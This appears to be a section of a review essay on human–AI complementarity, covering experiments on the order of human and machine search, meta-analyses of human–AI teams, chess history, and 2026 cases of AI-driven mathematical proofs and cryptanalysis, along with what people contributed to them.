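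In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested a different division of work, in which the AI narrows the options and the person chooses among them. They recruited 1,600 people to play a game about containing a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles by putting out one burning tile per turn. An AI agent scored every burning tile, and the player could choose only from those that scored close enough to the best one. The cutoff could be strict enough that the AI in effect made the decision, or loose enough that the player could choose any burning tile.

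At the best setting, players did about 30% better than players without help but only 2.3% better than the AI alone, on a score based on how many tiles caught fire. Near that setting, the system allowed only tiles that the AI rated within roughly a tenth of the full range from the top rating. This removed the serious mistakes and left people to choose between moves that the AI rated almost equally.

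In terms of the narrowing condition, the machine raised d by excluding bad moves, and the players lost little from the smaller spread because they had not been choosing well from the full range. They saw which tiles they could choose but not which one the AI preferred, so they had no single answer to anchor on. They also couldn't overrule the AI by a wide margin, which limited how many good decisions they could make worse.

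The size of the 2.3% gain is more informative than the fact that the pair did better. Straitouri and colleagues tested a range of settings that included letting the AI decide and letting the player choose freely, so the best setting could hardly do worse than the AI or the player alone. Choosing the best of many settings by their results also tends to overstate the gain slightly. No group had the player narrow the options and the AI choose, so the experiment shows that machine-first narrowing can work but doesn't compare it with the reverse.

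An experiment on stock control does include something close to the reverse. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 people in a classroom decide how much of a product to order in each period of a game. A standard formula suggested an order. In some rounds a language model saw the formula's suggestion and made its own recommendation, with reasons, and the person decided. In others the model decided, and the person could give it written guidance every four periods. The scores are profits on a common scale:

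| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Formula advises, person decides | 0.466 |
| Formula advises, model decides | 0.482 |
| Formula advises, model decides with a person's guidance | 0.464 |
| Formula and model advise, person decides | 0.534 |

People added clear value when they made the final decision but apparently none when they guided the model. The difference was highly significant, and the researchers had preregistered their hypotheses. This is evidence against a simple rule that people should guide the model first.

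However, the person who decided last acted in every period, while the one who gave guidance could act only in every fourth, so part of the difference may reflect how often people could intervene. Baek and colleagues say that stronger models, or better ways of turning a person's intentions into orders, could narrow the gap or even reverse it. The participants were not experienced stock managers, so the result is weak evidence of how much an expert's guidance would help.

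The orders suggest that deciding last helped because people could respond to missing shipments. In one round, some shipments never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as on their way. The model sometimes accounted for this and sometimes followed the formula. People who saw the shelves emptying ordered more. They could not have given that instruction at the start, because nobody yet knew that shipments would go missing.

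Baek and colleagues also compared two sequences with no person involved, so human expertise and anchoring could not affect the results. Over 1,320 simulated tasks, the score was 0.538 when a language model received the formula's suggestion and then decided, and 0.501 when the model first estimated demand and the formula then calculated the order. The formula alone scored 0.445 and the model alone 0.494. Sequence can therefore matter even between two programs, and here the score was higher when the more flexible one went second. However, the model also did different work in the two arrangements, so the comparison reflects roles as well as sequence.

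### What a good starting point is worth

These experiments mostly used people with no great advantage over the machine. Sen and Jakkaraju's claim is about experts, and their mergers experiment, in which an algorithm replaced the manager, supports it only weakly. Other studies have looked at what knowledge adds near the start of a search.

In *Domain Experts are Essential for Creativity in the Algorithmic Age*, Lazar, Lifshitz and colleagues (2025) describe a laboratory experiment with 104 people and a field experiment with 245 people from more than 40 countries. In the field experiment, participants proposed ways to reduce household food waste. Some used a standard search tool, and others used one that grouped results by concept and showed some from each group on the first page. Judges rated the ideas without knowing which tool each participant had used.

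With the standard tool, experts' ideas were no more creative than novices'. With the broader tool, novices improved slightly and experts produced ideas that the judges rated 11% more creative. Their ideas also fell into five distinct groups, compared with two for experts with the standard tool. Lazar and colleagues suggest that experts could see connections between distant ideas, and that a standard search kept leading them back to what they already believed.

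This fits the formula, in which a better chooser gains more from variety. It also suggests that experts may narrow their search too much on their own. But every participant typed a query, read the results and then wrote an idea, so the study compares tools and levels of expertise without varying the order of the steps. Experts may also differ from novices in other ways, such as motivation, and an idea rated as creative would not necessarily reduce waste.

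A study in quantum physics is a closer test of human starting points. In *Crowdsourcing human common sense for quantum control*, Jensen, Gajdacz and colleagues (2020) used a game in which players moved atoms as fast as possible without leaving them disturbed. In one problem, the player drags a laser trap to an atom and carries the atom back, like carrying a glass of water without making it slosh. A standard optimiser then starts from the path of the player's cursor and makes small improvements until it can find no more. The researchers compared these starting points with random ones.

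That problem had two good strategies. The trap can begin in front of the atom or behind it, and beginning behind is faster. From random starting points, the optimiser found essentially only the slower strategy, because a random path jumps around too much to keep the trap behind the atom for long enough. Smoother random paths led to the faster strategy in up to about 3.5% of runs, and the players' paths in about 13%. The players were ordinary members of the public, so they probably contributed an intuition about sloshing liquids rather than knowledge of physics.

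But a different standard optimiser, which adjusts one moment of the path at a time, found the faster strategy very efficiently from random starting points. The value of starting from players' solutions therefore depended on which optimiser was used next. In a second problem, players' and random starting points led to the same best solutions. In the third and hardest problem, players' starting points were better for some durations and random ones for others.

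The players' advantage was greatest when the researchers could optimise only a few starting points. In the hardest problem, 30 runs from the most promising player solutions gave a usable estimate of the shortest possible time in 95% of trials, compared with 7% for 30 runs from random starts. Reaching 95% took about 260 random starts. The comparison somewhat overstates the players' advantage, because the players had already partly optimised those solutions and the researchers had chosen the best of them. However, choosing the best random starts helped much less. The advantage shrank as the number of runs grew, which is consistent with what the narrowing condition implies when search becomes easier.

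An article on an earlier version of this game claimed that players succeeded where algorithms failed. Sels (2017) challenged that claim in *Can math beat gamers in Quantum Moves?*, and Grønlund (2019) confirmed in *Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves. A Verification* that standard algorithms with random starting points beat every player, as well as the methods that started from players' solutions. Jensen and colleagues report that an error in the original optimisation code invalidated the comparisons and led to the article's retraction. Starting from players' solutions had seemed valuable because it was tested against too weak an alternative.

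Grønlund also tried two better starting points. The first was a solution that Sels had derived from theory. Starting from it, an optimiser beat all the players and all the original article's methods in a single attempt. The second was based on patterns in the optimiser's own earlier results, and the optimiser also beat them from there. Valuable starting points therefore came from both an expert and a first round of machine search.

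In mathematics, the best evidence on having an expert start the search comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models write and revise programs while an automatic scorer keeps the better ones. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 problems. They report that it always performed much better when the user was an expert on the problem, and that insightful advice almost always improved the result significantly. These findings are the impressions of very experienced users rather than results from a controlled comparison.

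The AlphaEvolve researchers ran one problem with and without a hint. The aim was to find the smallest possible Nikodym set, which is a set of points on a finite grid of q² points such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only about q log q points. When the researchers told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, it immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number and eventually reached the full number. When q is 10,201, q^(3/2) is about 1,030,000 and q log q is about 94,000, ignoring constant factors.

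This comparison comes close to separating the effect of what the person knew from the effect of who went first, because the system and the problem stayed the same and a person gave input first both times. The hint indicated how good a solution could be without specifying methods, so it need not have narrowed the range of what the system tried, which is the usual drawback. Advice about methods carries more of that risk, since Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve uses whatever it can from any advice and keeps to the gist of it. The hint came from published results, so a program that searched the literature could also have supplied it.

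AlphaEvolve sometimes did worse when it used only the most capable language models than when it occasionally used cheaper, weaker ones as well. The researchers suspect that the weaker models' ideas, though worse on average, were different enough to help.

The opposite order also worked. For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve went first and built a promising but very complicated set. The mathematicians simplified it by hand, added ideas from probability and obtained a better construction than any previously known. Even this is hard to classify as human-first or machine-first, since a person had posed the problem and written the scorer before AlphaEvolve began. The order is also hard to classify in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which describes how 11 outside mathematicians used AlphaEvolve for three months. Each formulated a question with help from the research team and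 then ran experiments freely. Such use is probably closer to real research than a single handover, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show which order is better.

*Stable Menus of Public Goods* (June 2026) reports a small comparison in which the expert start stayed the same but the second problem-solver changed. Two researchers had written a five-page manuscript on a problem about choosing public goods, and a first-year PhD student then joined them and helped improve the result. A language model given the same manuscript did as well as the collaboration with the student. The model might have seen the published result in training, though the manuscript used quite different language and notation. In this one case, a model could take the student's place after an expert start. Measuring how much the start itself contributed would require giving the model the problem without the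 manuscript.

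## Whether a person still adds anything when the machine is stronger

A model replaced the PhD student on the public-goods problem, and a stronger one might replace the experts too. The largest body of evidence on what a person adds when working with a machine is the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They selected 74 of 5,126 papers, which included 106 experiments and provided 370 comparisons.

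For each comparison, Vaccaro and colleagues divided the difference in average scores by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores) to get a statistic called Hedges' g. If a test has a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the pair scored 2.3 points lower on average.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
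| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the machine was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People and machines together did better than the person alone when the person was stronger, but worse than the machine alone when the machine was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. The correction condition gives another reason, since a stronger machine leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers that a person might wrongly change. The person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, so the −0.54 effect mostly reflects people overruling machines. Only three experiments assigned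 separate sub-tasks to each side in advance, and their average effect was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is still unclear whether dividing the work helps.

The result for creating content comes from 34 comparisons and could be zero, although it differs significantly from the result for decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work mixes parts that need insight with routine parts that a machine can fill in. People may also still have been better than machines at such work in those years.

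Comparing a pair with the better of two measured scores makes the pair look slightly worse than it is. Suppose a person and a machine both truly score 75%, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. The better measured score will average about 76.7%, so a pair that also truly scores 75% will seem to lose 1.7 points on average. This bias matters mainly when the person and the machine perform about equally well, and it probably explains little of the −0.54.

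A bigger limitation is the age of the experiments, which date from January 2020 to June 2023 and used far weaker machines than those of late 2026. If the pattern held, better machines would have moved tasks from the group where pairs gained to the group where they lost, so the average should have worsened since then. But Vaccaro and colleagues found the pattern by comparing different tasks, and they had no data on how results for a single task changed as its machine improved. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

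### Whether people can learn when to overrule

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, attribute the poor average partly to the design of the experiments. They re-examined all 74 studies and found that a typical participant did about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice. Only ten studies showed participants the correct answer after each case.

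| Average g against the better of the two | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Studies in which the machine explained its answers | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Of these four averages, only the −0.31 differs clearly from zero. The evidence that feedback matters is weak across all the studies taken together, but fairly strong in those where the machine also gave explanations. Berger and colleagues infer that an explanation helps only people who can find out whether the machine was right. Without that check, people may accept a wrong answer because its explanation is fluent.

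No study gave feedback to only some of its participants, and the +0.30 comes from 24 comparisons. Experimenters who provide feedback may also differ in other ways from those who don't, though the pattern remained when Berger and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded.

Feedback could also improve the pair's accuracy by teaching people to defer to the machine. In three studies with data on every case, participants learned to follow a better machine when they had informative signals. If a person always follows a machine that gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, the pair also gets 900 right and the person adds nothing. To get past 900, the person has to learn which questions the machine gets wrong, and that takes more cases because a good machine makes few mistakes. Someone who sees 30 cases from a machine that is 90% accurate will see about three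 errors.

Even professionals can find it hard to combine their own judgment with a machine's. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The clinical history raised the radiologists' average accuracy, but the predictions did not, even though the system was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions helped when they were confident and did harm when they were uncertain.

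The radiologists gave the system's prediction too little weight relative to their own. They also treated the two predictions as independent, although both came from the same image. Suppose the radiologist and the system each start from even odds of disease and raise them to 3 to 1 because of a faint shadow. If their evidence were independent, the combined odds would be 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If both are reacting to the same shadow, the combined odds should still be about 3 to 1, or 75%.

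Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the machine. Radiologists would still have work under this arrangement. They also had an advantage because they had the clinical history, which the machine lacked, but that advantage lasts only until someone adds the history to the machine's inputs.

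### What happened in chess

Chess is the standard example of a game in which a person with a machine once beat the machine alone. The former world champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 and a year later tried playing with a computer's help. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov recalled beating Veselin Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, then drawing 3–3 a month later when both could consult a program, which cancelled Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

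Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won a 2005 freestyle chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. The amateurs ran several engines at once, noticed where the engines' results differed, and chose what the engines should examine further. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with machines could matter more than the strength of either the player or the computer.

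The end of this period is hard to date because freestyle tournaments became rare during the 2010s, and no run of results shows people's contribution shrinking year by year. That contribution shrank because engines became stronger. By December 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, had beaten the leading engine Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Engines at this level make few errors that a person can recognise, and a person who overrules one is usually wrong.

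Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think and may use engines, still gives people a chance to contribute. Nearly all games at the top level now end in draws. A skilled player may direct the engines better than a novice would, but this seldom changes the result, because the opponent's engines find the moves needed to draw.

Chess is good evidence that a partnership between a person and a machine can be temporary, but it is a poor guide to work outside search, because the rules of chess set the goal and no one has to explain the result.

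### What people did in the mathematics of late 2026

In mathematics, machines now do much of the search that people used to do. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether any setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many other results assumed, every method needs exponential time in the worst case. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n.

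According to the paper, an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input". It produced 14 million tokens (word fragments), which would cost $560 at the $40 per million that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists for a public model, though the internal model may be more expensive to run. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The paper's listing is labelled "Human understanding: some parts".

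Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song describe a similar division of work. In November they posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), which solves a problem open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest way to connect every point in a network, such as joining a group of towns with the least cable. The best earlier method that made no random choices took slightly more than linear time, meaning its running time grew a little faster than the network.

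In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes researchers who wrote that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas behind their result, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it. They had good reason to claim the result as their own, so their statement is more convincing than a company's description of its own product.

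Checking has also become partly automatic. Many of the new proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Aaronson says this establishes correctness well beyond what journals normally demand. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about, but that takes far less work than checking the proof.

Human understanding has not kept up with what AI can prove. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson describes how Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a central claim about prime numbers. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, so reading it at one line per second, without sleep, would take about 200 days.

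OpenAI released 372 results in one day in October. The next day, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson wrote that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof felt "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics".

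### Encouragement, persistence and a month of checking

Cryptography provides the most detailed record of what people did while the machine searched. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the model Claude Mythos Preview developed, each for about $100,000 in usage costs.

One attack targeted HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, which had survived two years of expert review. The model found and verified the attack in 60 hours. It reduced the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The one researcher who took part knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

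When one of the model's agents dismissed the key idea as infeasible, another found a way to make it work. The second agent thus played the corrective role that a human partner often has in theories of complementarity. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), points out that the attack extends well-known tools and needs no fundamentally new mathematics. Experts could presumably have found the attack, but none had.

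The other attack was on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, weakened to 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling. At first the model did not seriously try, because it judged an improvement impossible. A researcher wrote that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote its own set-up to look for new ideas, and made some progress on 6 rounds.

The researcher asked for seven rounds and sent three more substantive messages over the following days. When the model proposed switching to a different cipher, the researcher refused. Three days after the last message, the model found the main idea for an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one.

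The early runs failed and the later ones succeeded, so this is close to a comparison of the machine with and without a person. But it is only one case, and the later runs also had more time. The person's messages contained no cryptography, so the case doesn't show that expertise helped. The messages encouraged the model to aim high and kept it on its target, and a standing instruction might do the same.

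Anthropic reports a similar case in work on the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. The model tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. When Sumner asked it to try again, it coordinated about 60 agents for a day and a half and found a new bound, but did not prove the hypothesis. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going".

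The researchers contributed far more to checking the AES attack than to developing it. The model took a week to develop it, and two people then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key.

If finding an attack takes one week and checking it takes four, doubling the search speed shortens the project from 5 weeks to 4.5, while doubling the checking speed shortens it to 3. Better search therefore makes checking the more valuable skill, as long as machines can't do the checking. The two researchers were not cryptographers and had to learn the field as they went, so experts might have needed much less time.

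### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. In October 2025, the best agent produced work at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of the projects.

By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 41.3%. Anthropic lists 21.3% for its Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. The best agent therefore still falls short of the professional on most projects.

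A client can save money by trying an AI agent first even if the agent sometimes fails. Suppose a freelancer charges $100 for a project and an agent attempts it for $5. The client checks what the agent produces and hires the freelancer only if the work isn't good enough. At a success rate of 2.5%, this costs $102.50 on average plus the cost of checking, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3%, it costs $63.70 on average plus the cost of checking, so the client saves money if a check costs less than $36.30.

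The freelancer then loses about two projects in five, and someone has the new task of judging the agent's work. If that person mistakenly accepts a third of the failures, about 20 in every 100 clients get work that is worse than a professional's.

The index compares agents with people but has no group in which professionals use an agent. It can therefore show how much of the work an agent could take over, but not whether professionals would become redundant or much faster as scores rise.

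### Replacement, or a move to other work

On one reading, people are losing their place in search and will soon lose the tasks around it too. The person did none of the search in the 3-SAT case and contributed only a handful of short messages to it in the AES case. Machines are also taking over the remaining tasks. Agents now review one another's work, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. If chess is a guide, people may contribute by directing and checking machines for only a decade or two, and perhaps less where models improve faster than chess engines did.

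On the other reading, people are moving to choosing problems, checking results and explaining them. Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former physicist, challenged AI companies to do a calculation in particle theory that seemed out of reach. Claude did it about a month later, as von Hippel (2026) recounts in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*. He had picked the problem because he had once attempted something similar and knew how hard it was. Choosing a problem this way is close to what economists call judgement, and good choices become more valuable as machines solve more problems.

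People might also contribute by explaining proofs. A proof that nobody understands settles a question but gives mathematicians little to build on, and in one day the 372 results created a great deal to explain. However, nothing prevents a machine from explaining proofs too. Choosing problems may also give people little to do. The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859, and putting it on a list takes no special insight.

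Both readings can be partly right, since people may move to other tasks and find fewer of them. If the hours people spend on each result stay roughly constant as models improve, with more of that time going to checking and explaining, people are moving to other tasks. If the hours fall steadily in every task, machines are replacing them.

An experiment could separate the person's contributions more directly. Researchers could randomly assign open problems to a machine working alone, with an expert, with a non-expert, or with a simple program that prompts it to continue, using the same amount of computing in each case. If the machine did as well with the program as with the non-expert, the non-expert's only contribution would be prompting it to continue. If it did better with the expert than with the program or the non-expert, expertise would still help during the search.

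Such an experiment needs many problems. Suppose the machine solves 40% of them alone and 45% with an expert. Researchers would need about 1,500 problems in each of the two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the expert raised the rate to 60%, about 95 in each would be enough. Famous open problems are too scarce for this, so the experiment would have to use more ordinary research questions.

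What people add by checking is easier to test than what they add by choosing problems. Researchers could plant errors in a machine's arguments and count the ones people find after automatic checkers have finished. For the choice of problems, experts could rate proposals without knowing whether a person or a machine made them, then see years later which results others had used.

Few of the cases from 2026 compare the machine alone with a person and machine together. Two of the experiments on the order of search do, with opposite results. Doctors who saw an AI's analysis first scored slightly lower than the AI alone, while people who made decisions with a model's advice in the stock-control game did better than the model alone.

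The mathematical and cryptographic cases are also limited as evidence because companies choose which successes to publish. A list of problems that machines solved largely alone leaves out the problems that machines can't solve alone, where a person's help is most likely to matter.
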